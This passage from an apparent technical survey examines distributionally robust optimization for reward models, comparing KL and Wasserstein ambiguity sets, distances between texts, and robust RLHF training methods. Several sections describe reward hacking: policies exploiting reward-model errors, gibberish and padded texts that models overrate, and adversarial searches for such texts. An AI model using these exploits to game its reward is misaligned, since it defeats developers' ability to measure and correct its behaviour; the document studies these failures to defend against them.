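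Blanchet, Kuhn and colleagues (2023) prove in *Unifying Distributionally Robust Optimization via Optimal Transport Theory* that, for a compact set of outcomes, a worst case for an f-divergence ball also needs at most N + 1 points. N of these are the data points, and the extra one is the worst outcome anywhere in the set. In a Wasserstein ball, every point is instead a data point that has stayed in place or moved to an outcome worth the transport cost.

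The hard part of the formula is finding the best z. In *Data-driven distributionally robust optimization using the Wasserstein metric* (2017), Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn reduce the problem to a finite convex program when the loss is the maximum of finitely many concave functions. A neural network reward model does not generally have this form. For a finite list of B outcomes, Gao and Kleywegt give an exact program with about B² constraints, which is far too many if the list contains every possible text. A developer would have to search for bad answers near each graded one and could miss the worst.

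### What the guarantee requires

A loss has Lipschitz constant L if the losses of any two outcomes differ by at most L times the distance between them. Each unit of probability that moves a distance d then changes the average loss by at most Ld. Adding this up over the cheapest plan gives

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell]-\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\ell]\big|\;\le\;L\,W(Q,\hat P),$$

so the worst-case loss in a ball of radius θ exceeds the sample average by at most Lθ. In the example L = 0.9/7, and the worst case reaches this bound exactly.

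The inequality holds for any Q, inside or outside a chosen ball. The policy that always gives the output at 10 is at distance 8.5, so its loss is at most 0.1 + 0.129 × 8.5 = 1.19, against a true value of 1. An argument of this kind could fill the gap in step 3 of the support argument, because it limits the loss of a policy that shares no output with the data. But the limit depends on L, and estimating L from the graded outputs alone would give 0, since they all have the same loss. The developer therefore has to assume how fast the loss can change away from the data.

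For a reward model, an outcome is an answer together with its grade, so the metric must also define the distance between grades. If the distance between different grades is infinite, probability moved to another answer keeps its original grade. Suppose all four graded outputs are graded 0.9, and two reward models predict all four correctly. For the output at 10, the first model predicts 0.9 and the second predicts 0.2. With a radius of 0.5, the robust absolute error is zero for the first model and 0.071 × 0.7 = 0.05 for the second.

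Both models would have a robust loss of zero under a KL ball. Under the Wasserstein ball, the first has the lower robust loss because it gives the unseen answer the same grade as its neighbours. If people would grade that answer 0.2, the first model is the wrong choice, and a policy can exploit its overestimate. If the distance between different grades is finite, the adversary can put some probability on the lower grade at any positive radius. But the greater the distance for moving to the answer and changing its grade, the less probability the adversary can put there.

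Gao and Kleywegt also prove a version of the bound for losses that can jump. If losses at distance d differ by at most Ld + M, the worst case exceeds the average by at most Lθ + M. Suppose deleting "not" from an answer changes the loss by 0.3 but moves the answer only a tiny distance. Keeping L small enough to be useful then requires an M of about 0.3, and M does not shrink with the radius θ.

If the loss grows faster than the transport cost, the worst case can be infinite at every positive radius. Suppose the order is 1 and the loss is an outcome's squared distance from the data. Moving a fraction θ/D of the probability a distance D uses the whole budget θ and adds (θ/D) × D² = θD to the average loss. With θ = 0.5 and D = 1,000, the adversary moves 0.05% of the probability and adds 500. Order 2 avoids this because its budget limits the average squared distance. Losses between 0 and 1, such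 as the error on a bounded grade, never cause this problem.

Even a finite worst-case loss may depend on extremely distant outputs. Gao and Kleywegt give an example in which all the data lie at 0 and the loss is zero up to a point a, then rises by 1 per unit of distance. With a = 1 and a ball of radius θ = 0.5, moving 1% of the probability to 50 gives an average loss of 0.49, and moving 0.1% to 500 gives 0.499. Moving less probability further brings the average loss closer to 0.5 but never reaches it, so no worst-case distribution exists. A Wasserstein ball of order 1 limits the average distance that probability moves, so the adversary favours nearby outputs only when distant ones do not have proportionally higher losses.

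### When every output is equally far away

If the metric sets the distance between any two different outcomes to 1, the Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the least probability that must move to turn one into the other, which is their total variation distance. The Wasserstein ball is then the total variation ball, as Gao and Kleywegt note, so any advantage a Wasserstein ball has over total variation comes from the metric. In the four-output example, a radius of 0.5 now lets half the probability move to the unseen output, wherever it lies, and the robust loss rises from 0.164 to 0.55.

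A metric with an upper limit has a milder form of the same weakness. If no two outputs are more than D apart, a ball of radius θ allows any single output to have a probability of at least θ/D. If the distances in the example stop growing at 2, the radius of 0.5 allows a probability of 25% at position 10,000, the same as at position 10. For texts, the developer has to choose the metric, and the distances it assigns between very different texts matter as much as those between similar ones.

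### How large the ball must be

The radius can be chosen to make the ball a confidence region for the distribution that generated the sample. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn note that a Wasserstein ball can contain even a continuous true distribution with any desired confidence, but a KL ball around the sample cannot.

The required radius shrinks very slowly in high dimensions. Liu, Van Parys and Lam (2023), in *Smoothed f-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization*, give the standard bound for outcomes with d > 2 dimensions:

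$$\Pr\big[W(P,\hat P_N)>\theta\big]\le C\,e^{-cN\theta^d}\quad\text{for }\theta\le 1.$$

Here P is the true distribution, P̂_N is the sample of N draws, and C and c depend on d and P. To keep the right-hand side at or below α, the radius must be at least (log(C/α)/(cN))^(1/d). This minimum shrinks as N^(−1/d).

In d dimensions, balls of radius r around N data points cover a volume proportional to N·r^d, so a new draw typically lies about N^(−1/d) from its nearest data point. Turning the sample into the true distribution therefore means moving nearly all the probability about that far. With a million observations, N^(−1/d) is 0.01 in three dimensions, 0.25 in ten and 0.87 in a hundred. Halving the Wasserstein radius takes about a thousand times as much data in ten dimensions and 10³⁰ times as much in a hundred. For continuous distributions, a better proof could not improve this rate, because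 the average distance between the sample and the true distribution shrinks no faster than N^(−1/d). The distance can shrink faster when the data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface.

The main reply is that the ball does not need to contain the true distribution, as Duchi and colleagues showed for f-divergences. Liu and colleagues explain that a small order-1 Wasserstein ball adds a penalty of roughly the radius times the loss's Lipschitz constant. The penalty only needs to cover the error in the average loss, which is typically of order 1/√N in any dimension, so a much smaller radius can be enough. Such results usually require limits on the complexity of the set of candidate loss functions. Liu and colleagues add that the slow rate alone does not prove that the larger balls are too conservative, though they look too conservative compared with the smaller ones.

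Both approaches assume that future outcomes come from the distribution behind the sample. If that distribution will change, the radius can stay fixed, as with an f-divergence ball. Kido (2022) uses a fixed radius in *Distributionally Robust Policy Learning with Wasserstein Distance*. In his example, a state government must decide who should join an employment programme, and the only trial took place in another state. Earlier methods required the outcomes in the new population to be absolutely continuous with respect to those in the old one. This requirement may fail, so Kido uses a Wasserstein ball of order 1 for the outcomes. On data from American welfare-to-work experiments of the early 1980s, the resulting rule produced better average outcomes in the target population than a naive one.

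The set of shifts in Kido's method is only partly a Wasserstein set. The distribution of people's characteristics, such as age and previous earnings, must still be absolutely continuous with respect to the distribution in the trial. If the trial included nobody over sixty, the method does not extend to a population that does.

For a reward model, the relevant change is the one policy optimization causes. A ball contains the optimized policy only if its radius is at least the policy's distance from the graded answers, which is 8.5 in the example. Adding more answers from the original model does not reduce that distance to zero.

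### Sets that both reweight and move probability

An optimizer can make known kinds of answer more common and also find new ones, so several researchers combine divergences with transport. How they combine the two determines whether the ambiguity set covers remote outputs. The table reuses the four graded outputs, with a transport radius of 0.5 and a KL radius of 3.

| Set | Largest probability of an output at 10 | Largest probability of an output at 10,000 |
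|---|---|---|
| KL ball alone | 0 | 0 |
| Wasserstein ball alone | 0.071 | 0.00005 |
| Intersection of the two balls | 0 | 0 |
| Reweight first, then move | 0.071 | 0.00005 |
| Move first, then reweight | 1 | 0.37 |

The last row is a Wasserstein-smoothed f-divergence, which Liu and colleagues define as

$$D_f^{\varepsilon}(Q\,\|\,\hat P)=\inf\big\{D_f(Q\,\|\,R)\;:\;W(\hat P,R)\le\varepsilon\big\}.$$

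The adversary first moves the sample to an intermediate distribution R at a distance of at most ε, then reweights R within the divergence radius. In the example, R can give the output at 10 a probability of 0.071. Reweighting R to put all the probability on this output requires a KL divergence of log(1/0.071) = 2.64 nats. A set with a transport radius of 0.5 and a KL radius of 2.64 therefore contains the policy that always gives the unseen output. A Wasserstein ball alone needs a radius of 8.5 to contain this policy, and a KL ball alone does not contain it at any finite radius.

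In this set, an output's distance does little to limit how much probability the adversary can give it. Moving the output from 10 to 10,000 divides its probability under R by about 1,400, but the KL divergence required to always give that output rises only from 2.64 to 9.9. Liu and colleagues also define the opposite order, in which the adversary reweights the sample and then moves it. In that order, the transport budget limits how much probability can reach a distant output, however large the KL radius.

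The first order describes policy optimization better. A sample of graded answers lies within some Wasserstein distance of the model that produced it, and training a policy from that model reweights the model's outputs. If ε is at least that distance and the KL radius is large enough to allow the reweighting, the smoothed ball contains the trained policy. But the ball may also contain policies that put much of their probability on bad, very remote outputs, so the robust loss can be close to the maximum.

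Liu and colleagues had a different purpose. Their main results concern a fixed distribution behind the data and use reverse KL, whose balls already admit unseen outputs at any distance. For data drawn uniformly from the interval between −1 and 1, and for any radius, they construct a continuous loss function and prove that, without smoothing, some decision's true cost is certain to exceed its robust cost. With any positive amount of smoothing, the chance that this happens for any decision falls at least as fast as e^(−rN), where r is the divergence radius, apart from factors that grow more slowly.

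Their finite-sample bound still depends on the dimension. With a related form of smoothing, the bound multiplies e^(−rN) by (8/ε)^m, where m is the number of balls of radius ε/2 needed to cover all possible outcomes. This number grows exponentially with the dimension.

Blanchet and colleagues build reweighting into the transport. They attach a weight to each outcome and start every data point at weight 1. The adversary can change a point's position, its weight or both, as long as the weights average 1. Each outcome's loss is multiplied by its weight. The result is an f-divergence ball if changing position has an infinite transport cost, and a Wasserstein ball if changing weight does. For divergences that admit unseen outcomes, they add the worst possible outcome to the nominal distribution with a weight of zero, so that the adversary can increase that weight. They also allow a stricter condition,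 that the weights average 1 separately for each data point.

The cost function determines how far this set reaches. Suppose it adds a KL penalty for reweighting to a movement penalty equal to the distance times the probability moved. If the movement penalty applies to the probability before reweighting, the adversary can move one seventh of the total from position 3 to 10 for a penalty of 1, then multiply its weight by seven for a penalty of log 7. The policy that always gives the output at 10 therefore has a total penalty of 2.9. If the movement penalty applies to the probability after reweighting, the same policy has a total penalty of about 7.9. For an output at 10,000, the two totals are 10.2 and about 9,998, so only the second method keeps the penalty for remote outputs large.

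Wei, Yu and Zhang, in *A Gauge Set Framework for Flexible Robustness Design*, describe both f-divergence and Wasserstein shifts as reweightings of the nominal distribution. In their example, a city choosing a site for an emergency centre uses an f-divergence to allow for changes in how often incidents occur and a Wasserstein set to allow for poor records in some districts. The planner can require a shift to satisfy both limits, or allow the sum of one shift of each kind. The framework assumes that the nominal distribution already covers every possible outcome. The set therefore contains remote outputs only because the modeller included them in the nominal distribution, as happens when that distribution is a language model that gives every text some probability.

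Intersecting ambiguity sets instead aims to rule out implausible distributions. *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Şen, Selvi and colleagues, 2026) constructs one ambiguity set for each source of evidence and protects against the distributions that lie in all of them. The type of set is matched to the fault in each source. A total variation ball suits data with a known share of outliers, and a Wasserstein ball of order infinity suits measurements with bounded noise.

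Intersecting a Wasserstein ball with a KL ball around the graded answers would remove every unseen answer, because the KL ball excludes them all. A KL ball around the language model would be more useful. It would keep unseen answers that the model is reasonably likely to write, and it would limit the probability of strings that are close to a graded answer under the metric but the model would almost never produce.

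Intersections are hard to compute. For Wasserstein balls of order 2, even deciding whether the intersection is empty is NP-hard when both the number of sources and the dimension can grow, so an efficient general method is unlikely to exist. Known exact methods for balls around samples consider every combination of one data point from each source, so three sources with a thousand points each produce a billion combinations. Şen and colleagues calculate an upper bound on the worst-case loss instead. They rewrite the problem as separate worst cases, one for each set, linked by functions that act as Lagrange multipliers. They then restrict those functions to affine ones, which keeps the bound valid but may loosen it. In an experiment with a classifier trained on noisy moments and histograms, the method roughly halved the gap to the best achievable performance, compared with training on a single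 set.

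## Choosing a distance between texts

The guarantee from a Wasserstein ball depends on which texts count as close. Choosing a distance is easy on a number line, but a developer has several candidates for texts, and each puts different answers inside a small ball.

### A condition on the reward model's errors

Let gap(y) be the reward model's score for a text y minus the text's true quality. A metric d suits this problem if the gap changes slowly with distance, so that some modest constant L satisfies

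$$|\mathrm{gap}(y)-\mathrm{gap}(y')|\;\le\;L\,d(y,y')$$

for every pair of texts. By the Lipschitz bound in the previous section, a policy's average gap then exceeds the average gap on the graded answers by at most L times the policy's Wasserstein distance from them. Two nearby texts may still differ widely in quality, as long as their scores differ by about the same amount.

Checking the condition requires knowing where the reward model errs. For any two graded answers, L must be at least the difference between the reward model's errors on them divided by the distance between them. Grading more answers can raise this lower bound, so data can refute a proposed L but can't confirm it.

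An ideal distance is d(y, y′) = |gap(y) − gap(y′)|, which satisfies the condition with L = 1. But a developer who could compute this distance from any text to two graded answers with different gaps could work out the text's own gap. Subtracting that gap from the score would give the text's true quality, so the developer would not need robust optimization. Practical metrics are substitutes that the developer can compute without knowing the gaps.

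### Counting edits

Suppose a visitor asks when a museum is open, and people have graded the answer "The museum opens at nine and closes at five every day except Monday." Here are four variants that nobody has graded:

- **Paraphrase:** "You can visit from 9 a.m. until 5 p.m., Tuesday through Sunday."
- **One-word error:** the graded answer with "Friday" in place of "Monday".
- **Padded version:** the graded answer followed by "Planning a visit is a wonderful idea, and knowing the opening hours in advance will help you to make the most of your time."
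- **Nonsense:** "Lamp seven of lamp green lamp seven of green lamp lamp seven green."

Edit distance is the smallest number of words you must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. The scores and qualities below are invented, but the edit distances are exact. The last column gives the largest probability each text can have under any distribution in the Wasserstein ball of order 1 and radius 0.5 around the graded answer.

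| Text | Score | True quality | Gap | Edits | Change in gap per edit | Largest probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graded answer | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| Paraphrase | 0.80 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 13 | 0.008 | 0.038 |
| One-word error | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Padded version | 0.95 | 0.70 | 0.25 | 24 | 0.010 | 0.021 |
| Nonsense | 0.95 | 0 | 0.95 | 13 | 0.073 | 0.038 |

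Neither the paraphrase nor the nonsense shares a word with the graded answer, so both are 13 edits away from it. The wrong day is one edit away and forces L to be at least 0.75. With L = 0.75, the bound for a policy that always gives the nonsense is 0.75 × 13 = 9.75, although no gap can exceed 1.

If the ball restricts the policy, it lets the policy name the wrong day half the time but give the correct paraphrase at most 4% of the time. If the ball is a set of shifts to guard against, an adversary who knew the true qualities would move half the probability to the wrong day, raising the average gap to 0.375. Moving probability to the nonsense instead would raise the gap only to 0.037, so a small ball gives almost no protection against the nonsense, which is the worst of the four variants. A ball of order infinity with a radius of one edit contains the wrong-day answer and none of the other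 three variants.

But the developer does not know the true qualities. If probability keeps its grade when it moves, as in the previous section's example, robust training worsens the error by pushing the score for the wrong-day answer up from 0.85 towards 0.9.

Small edits often change meaning more than complete rewrites do. *Sentence Smith* (Li, Michail and colleagues, 2025) generates such edits automatically by converting a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, altering the graph and turning it back into text. Two edits turn "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake", while the paraphrase "A tiger is being bitten by a serpent" takes eight. Two annotators checked 200 of the generated sentences and judged that at least 98% differed in meaning from the original.

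### Sentence embeddings

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, intended to be similar for texts of similar meaning. The usual way to compare two embeddings is cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point in the same direction as vectors and 0 if they are perpendicular. One minus the cosine similarity serves as a distance. It is not a metric, because the distances from text A to text B and from B to text C can add up to less than the distance from A to C. The angle between the vectors is a metric and ranks pairs in the same order.

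Published measurements suggest that the wrong-day answer would again lie close to the graded one. Frias (2026), in *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals*, tested a deployed check that compares an instruction with its rewritten version and flags the pair if their cosine similarity is below 0.60. It caught none of 56 rewrites that changed the meaning, including one with a cosine of 0.96 that replaced "withhold the study drug" with "administer the study drug". Cosines ranged from 0.832 to 0.9997 for the altered instructions and from 0.869 to 0.993 for 15 faithful rewrites, so no threshold could separate the two groups well. The check did especially badly on changed quantities or units. A randomly chosen rewrite with such a change was further from the original than a randomly chosen faithful one only 16% of the time in one collection and 7% in the other.

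In one example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026), a sentence is closer to its negation than to a near-copy. Two long sentences about grants that differed by two words had a cosine similarity of 0.96, while one such sentence and its copy with "not" inserted had a cosine similarity of 0.98. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) attributes the general problem to the definition of semantic similarity, which is based mainly on topic and leaves out negation. Faithful paraphrases also change embeddings. *PTEB* (2025) reports that the average performance of embedding models dropped across seven language tasks when paraphrases replaced the test texts.

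Embeddings do reflect meaning to some extent. In Frias's data, reversing an instruction moved the embedding less than restating it faithfully in all 180 comparisons, but reversals shared about 72% of their words with the original and restatements only about 6%. When Frias compared reversals and restatements with similar word overlap, the reversal moved the embedding more in 29 of 36 comparisons. The two strongest embedding models distinguished reversals from close paraphrases fairly well. These collections are small, with ten pairs per condition and a single annotator. They show that the problem comes partly from how people write, since correcting or corrupting an answer usually means changing one word, while rephrasing it means changing a whole sentence. A ball around graded answers has to deal with both kinds of change.

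The nearest evidence on padding and nonsense comes from search engines that rank passages by the cosine between a passage's embedding and the query's. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, inserted unrelated sentences into highly relevant passages, and 31% of the insertions raised the similarity to the query. They also used the model's gradients to choose token swaps in irrelevant passages. After 16 edit steps on average, every passage they tried was closer to the query than all 8.8 million passages in the collection. An optimizer that can search for nonsense close to a graded answer in embedding distance has a good chance of finding some, even though random nonsense may well be far away.

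The cosine distance also has an upper limit of 2. For any text, a ball of radius 0.1 therefore contains a distribution that gives that text a probability of at least 5%, by the argument for bounded metrics in the previous section.

### The reward model's own features

A reward model built on a language model usually turns a text into a vector of features h(y) and computes the score from it with a final linear layer, as w·h(y) plus a constant. Distance between feature vectors has an advantage over the other two candidates, because the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

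$$|\mathrm{score}(y)-\mathrm{score}(y')|\;\le\;\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h(y)-h(y')\rVert .$$

The score therefore cannot change quickly with distance. But the gap also includes true quality, which the inequality does not constrain. If the reward model's features do not depend on which day the museum closes, the distance between the graded answer and the wrong-day answer is zero. Their qualities differ by 0.8, so no finite L satisfies the condition. Feature distance fails exactly where the features omit a difference that people care about. The nonsense in the example could also be close to the graded answer, since its score is only 0.05 higher.

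Real reward models often represent the difference between a good answer and an exploitative one, even when they score the pair wrongly. *HARVE* (2026) collects 1,203 pairs of good and hacked answers covering 13 patterns of reward hacking. It finds several directions in the models' internal features that are associated with hacking, then removes the part of w along those directions. This improved robustness across eight reward models without retraining. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on a reward model's internal representations, and the detector helped suppress exploits outside its training domain. Plain Euclidean distance gives no special weight to such directions. A developer could stretch the metric along them, but finding them requires examples of the exploits.

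### Attacks on reward models and what retraining changed

Adversarial tests search for texts that a reward model overrates. A failed search can't certify the model, because a certificate requires proof that no such text exists within a given distance. Tamber and colleagues found that models could look misleadingly robust when the search was short.

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained a language model by reinforcement learning to write answers that one reward model scores highly and a second scores very low. They kept an answer only if the disagreement was more than 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting model's answers. This disagreement is their only measure of how unusual a text is. Human judges confirmed that the attack had found a real error in 100%, 83% and 79% of the samples for three leading reward models. An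 attack that replaced words with synonyms succeeded in only 13% to 20%. Some of the overrated answers repeated the prompt, lacked punctuation or contained nonsense in the middle of a long text.

Bukharin and colleagues then paired each attack with an ordinary answer, marked the ordinary answer as better, and trained a new reward model on the original data plus about 1,000 such pairs. This added some of the missing outputs to the sample without paying anyone to grade them. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked. Policies trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as before, while accuracy on a standard benchmark hardly changed (83.3% to 84.0%). Adding many more pairs made the resulting policy worse, possibly because the attacks resembled one another. The procedure took about three times as much computing as ordinary training.

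Some unusual texts get high reward-model scores and others get low ones. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, trained language models to produce meaningless text that a top-ranked reward model scores highly. This text averaged 33.6 and 43.8 in two set-ups, against 17.5 for reference answers by GPT-5. Sequences of random tokens averaged −3.4, and none outscored its reference answer. Both kinds of text are nonsense and unlike ordinary answers, so a measure of a text's distance from the data would flag the harmless random tokens along with the harmful sequences.

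Their results also show that the gap can change abruptly. In the first set-up, texts cut off at 1,792 tokens scored about 7 on average, and the full texts of 2,048 tokens scored above 30. Both had negligible true quality, so the gap rose by at least 23 points over 256 inserted tokens, and L must be at least 0.09 per token under edit distance. A bound with that L permits an error of 18 points after 200 edits, which is more than the average score of a GPT-5 answer.

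Tamber and colleagues measured how many edits it takes to make a rejected answer outscore the preferred one, and how training changes that number. One of their training methods is close to using a Wasserstein ball of order infinity. It moves the embeddings of a text's tokens within a ball of fixed radius, in the direction that most increases the loss, and trains the reward model on the result. The moved embeddings may not correspond to any real text. The combined method in the table adds training on simple character and word edits, gradient-guided swaps, and unrelated sentences inserted into answers. Each entry gives the share of attacks that succeeded within 512 steps and, in brackets, the average number of steps, counting failures as 512.

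| Reward model's training | Simple character and word edits | Gradient-guided swaps | Swaps proposed by a language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93% (98) | 95% (94) | 99% (49) |
| Embedding ball | 89% (148) | 93% (123) | 98% (66) |
| Matching scores for paraphrases | 93% (128) | 94% (118) | 99% (61) |
| Four methods combined | 63% (276) | 65% (272) | 97% (83) |

The embedding ball helped a little against every type of edit. Combined training helped much more against the first two types, which its training data included, but barely reduced the success rate of natural-looking swaps. Stronger embedding-ball training gave no reliable protection against inserted sentences. These results suggest that a ball protects mainly against changes that are small under its metric.

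The partial protection was still useful in practice. In one comparison, a language model judge rated the policy trained with the combined reward model better in 46% of cases and the policy trained with the ordinary one better in 40%. The first policy also stayed closer to its starting model in KL divergence.

### Learning the distance from data

Since no standard distance fits, a developer might estimate one. Zhu, Hepburn and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning*, a survey, count a badly specified transport cost among the modelling choices that decide whether a method succeeds. Blanchet, Kang and colleagues (2017), in *Data-Driven Optimal Transport Cost Selection for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, propose learning the cost from the training data. They describe each example by a vector x and use the distance

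$$d_\Lambda(x,x')=\sqrt{(x-x')^{T}\Lambda\,(x-x')},$$

where the matrix Λ determines how much each direction counts. The procedure runs as follows.

1. List the pairs of examples that should be close. In their experiments these are near neighbours with the same label.
2. List the pairs that should be far apart, which are those with different labels.
3. Choose the Λ that minimizes the total squared distance over the first list, while keeping the total over the second list above a fixed level.
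4. Use the learned distance as the transport cost, and choose the radius by cross-validation.

Moving an example by the same amount now counts as a larger distance in directions that tend to change its label than in other directions. For logistic regression, Blanchet and colleagues show that if Λ is diagonal with entries Λᵢ, and labels cannot change, the robust loss equals the ordinary loss plus the radius times √(Σβᵢ²/Λᵢ), where βᵢ are the model's coefficients. Suppose an informative feature has Λ = 4 and an irrelevant one has Λ = ¼. A coefficient of 1 on the informative feature alone adds half the radius to the loss, while the same coefficient on the irrelevant feature alone adds twice the radius. The model therefore learns to rely on the informative feature.

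On each of six small data sets, with 20 to 150 training examples, the learned distance gave a lower average test loss than ordinary regularized logistic regression. Accuracy rose from 0.811 to 0.887 on one data set but fell from 0.930 to 0.919 on another. The test examples came from random splits of the same data, so the experiments do not show how the distance performs when the data distribution shifts.

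For a reward model, the distance should be large between texts with different gaps. Suppose people grade the wrong-day answer in the museum example, and the developer learns a distance that puts it 13 units from the original instead of 1 and leaves the other distances unchanged. The largest change in gap per unit of distance from the original then falls from 0.75 to 0.073. The bound for the policy that always gives the nonsense falls from 9.75 to 0.95, which is its true gap. But a ball of radius 0.5 now allows the wrong-day answer a probability of at most 0.038, so protecting against that answer requires a larger radius.

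This distance may be wrong in the same places as the reward model, because the developer learns both from the same kind of data. Frias tried a simple repair of this type, a classifier that used cosine similarity and word overlap to predict whether a rewrite kept the meaning. Frias fitted it on one set of texts and tested it, unchanged, on two other collections. It scored 0.750 on the first and 0.533, close to the chance level of 0.5, on the second, which came from a separate writing session. Frias had predicted that it would pass. The second score was lower because faithful rewrites shared between 11% and 50% of their words with the original in the first collection, but between 6% and 79% in the second.

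An optimizer makes the problem harder than a change of author does. If training uses a learned distance to penalize a policy for straying from the graded answers, the policy gains by finding bad texts that the distance wrongly places near those answers, as the attacks on search engines did. *Doubly Robust Data-Driven Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2017), a follow-up to Blanchet and colleagues' method, uses robust optimization to calibrate the transport cost itself. That can allow for noise in the training data, but it can't reveal errors on texts unlike any in that data.

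### What a rough distance can still order

A distance that is too inaccurate to give a useful bound may still rank some policies correctly. Suppose that, for every text y, the developer's distance from the graded answer y′ lies between c and C times the ideal distance |gap(y) − gap(y′)|. The average distance that probability moves from the graded answer to any policy then also lies between c and C times its ideal value. If one policy's ideal distance is more than C/c times another's, the developer's distance ranks the two correctly.

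In the museum example, edit distance ranges from 1.3 times the ideal distance, for the wrong day, to 130 times, for the paraphrase. It is guaranteed to order two policies correctly only if their ideal distances differ by a factor of almost 100. The learned distance that moves the wrong-day answer to 13 reduces this factor to about 9.5. If a good and a bad answer have the same features, c is zero and the argument provides no guarantee.

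Bukharin and colleagues found a similar pattern for disagreement between reward models, which is a rough sign of unfamiliarity but not a distance between texts. Disagreement had almost no correlation with true quality among ordinary answers from the starting model (−0.05), but the correlation was −0.70 among the attack answers, where disagreement was much higher. They therefore advise against penalizing disagreement throughout policy training and use it only to pick out extreme cases for retraining. This requires a roughly correct ranking of answers and no value of L, but it misses any bad answer that both reward models overrate.

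## Ambiguity sets used in training reward models and language models

Most attempts to use ambiguity sets in language-model training place the set around data, though not always the same data. *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* trains a robust reward model and then a robust policy. *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025) adds a KL ball (KLDPO) or a Wasserstein ball (WDPO) to direct preference optimization (DPO). DRO-REBEL (*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*) and DRTO (*Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF*; Jin, Hu and Paschalidis, 2026) build a new set in every training round from the policy's latest answers. DRRO (*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*; Wang,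 Liu and Blanchet, 2026) places the set around reward values instead.

| Method | What is uncertain | Ambiguity set | What the algorithm computes | What the tests changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust reward model | Mix of prompts and compared answers | Total variation ball | Weights on a small batch | Benchmark prompts and answers |
| Robust policy training | Mix of prompts | Total variation ball | Weights on a small batch | Benchmark prompts and answers |
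| KLDPO | Prompts, answers and preferences | KL ball | Weights on the comparisons | Preferences and benchmark tasks |
| WDPO | Prompts, answers and preferences | Wasserstein ball | A gradient penalty | Preferences and benchmark tasks |
| DRO-REBEL | The policy's latest answers and their scores | Wasserstein, KL or χ² ball | A gradient penalty or weights | Preferences |
| DRTO | Mix of the policy's latest answers | KL or χ² ball | Weights or a variance penalty | Wording, format and language of maths questions |
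| DRRO | The reward of every possible answer | Wasserstein ball around the rewards | A bonus for some sampled answers | How far optimization had gone |

Only the DRRO test directly examines over-optimization, by scoring the trained policy with a second reward model that training does not use.

### Reweighting a minibatch

Each comparison in the reward model's training data has a prompt, a preferred answer and a rejected one. The loss on a comparison is −log σ(d), where d is the preferred answer's score minus the rejected answer's, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)). The robust version in *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* repeats four steps.

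1. Draw a minibatch, a small random part of the data, with n comparisons.
2. Compute the loss on each comparison under the current reward model.
3. Find the weights that maximize the weighted loss, within a total variation distance ρ of equal weights.
4. Change the reward model's parameters to reduce this weighted loss, then draw another minibatch.

Suppose a minibatch has five comparisons with losses of 0.2, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 1.2. The reward model ranks the last one wrongly, since a loss of 1.2 means d is about −0.84. With ρ = 0.2, the adversary moves all the first comparison's weight to the last, which then has a weight of 0.4. The weighted average loss rises from 0.58 to 0.78.

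Step 3 assigns weights only to comparisons in the minibatch, so whatever the radius, the algorithm never considers a distribution that includes ungraded answers or graded answers from other minibatches. An unrestricted total variation ball around the data would also contain distributions with unseen answers.

The paper gives a bound of order √(log n/n) on the gap between a minibatch's expected robust loss and the robust loss for the whole data distribution. This bound can't hold for every data distribution. Suppose one comparison in a billion has a loss 1 higher than all the others. Within a total variation ball of radius 0.1, its probability can rise to 0.1, which adds 0.1 to the robust loss. But even a minibatch of a million comparisons would almost never contain it. The bound therefore needs a further condition, such as a limit on how rare the worst comparisons can be.

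The main experiment trained Gemma-2B, a small open model, on 400,000 comparisons from the Unified-Feedback collection. It was tested on RewardBench, where a model has to pick the better of two fixed answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent, with standard errors from five runs.

| Radius ρ | Reasoning | Hard chat questions | Average of four categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 66.8 ± 1.8 | 45.0 ± 0.4 | 72.3 ± 0.4 |
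| 0.1 | 68.9 ± 0.3 | 44.3 ± 0.4 | 72.7 ± 0.1 |
| 0.2 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 42.5 ± 0.6 | 72.9 ± 0.5 |
| 0.4 | 52.1 ± 7.3 | 33.5 ± 3.7 | 61.0 ± 4.0 |
| 1 | 44.7 ± 10.9 | 32.3 ± 7.5 | 46.4 ± 8.7 |

The best average gain, 0.6 points, is about as large as its standard error. The gain in reasoning is more convincing, at 4.6 points with a standard error of about 2.4, but accuracy on hard chat questions fell. The paper also reports a gain of 23.4 points on one reasoning subset at ρ = 0.4, but this comes from a single run. Average reasoning accuracy over five runs at the same radius was much worse than under ordinary training.

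At ρ = 1, the adversary puts all the weight on the comparison with the highest loss in each minibatch. Many of these comparisons may be mislabeled, which could explain why average accuracy fell below the 50% expected from guessing.

### An adversary that relies on the reward model

The same paper then trains a policy with a robust version of proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF. The policy answers a minibatch of prompts, and the adversary shifts weight towards the prompts whose answers have the lowest reward-model scores after subtracting the KL penalty.

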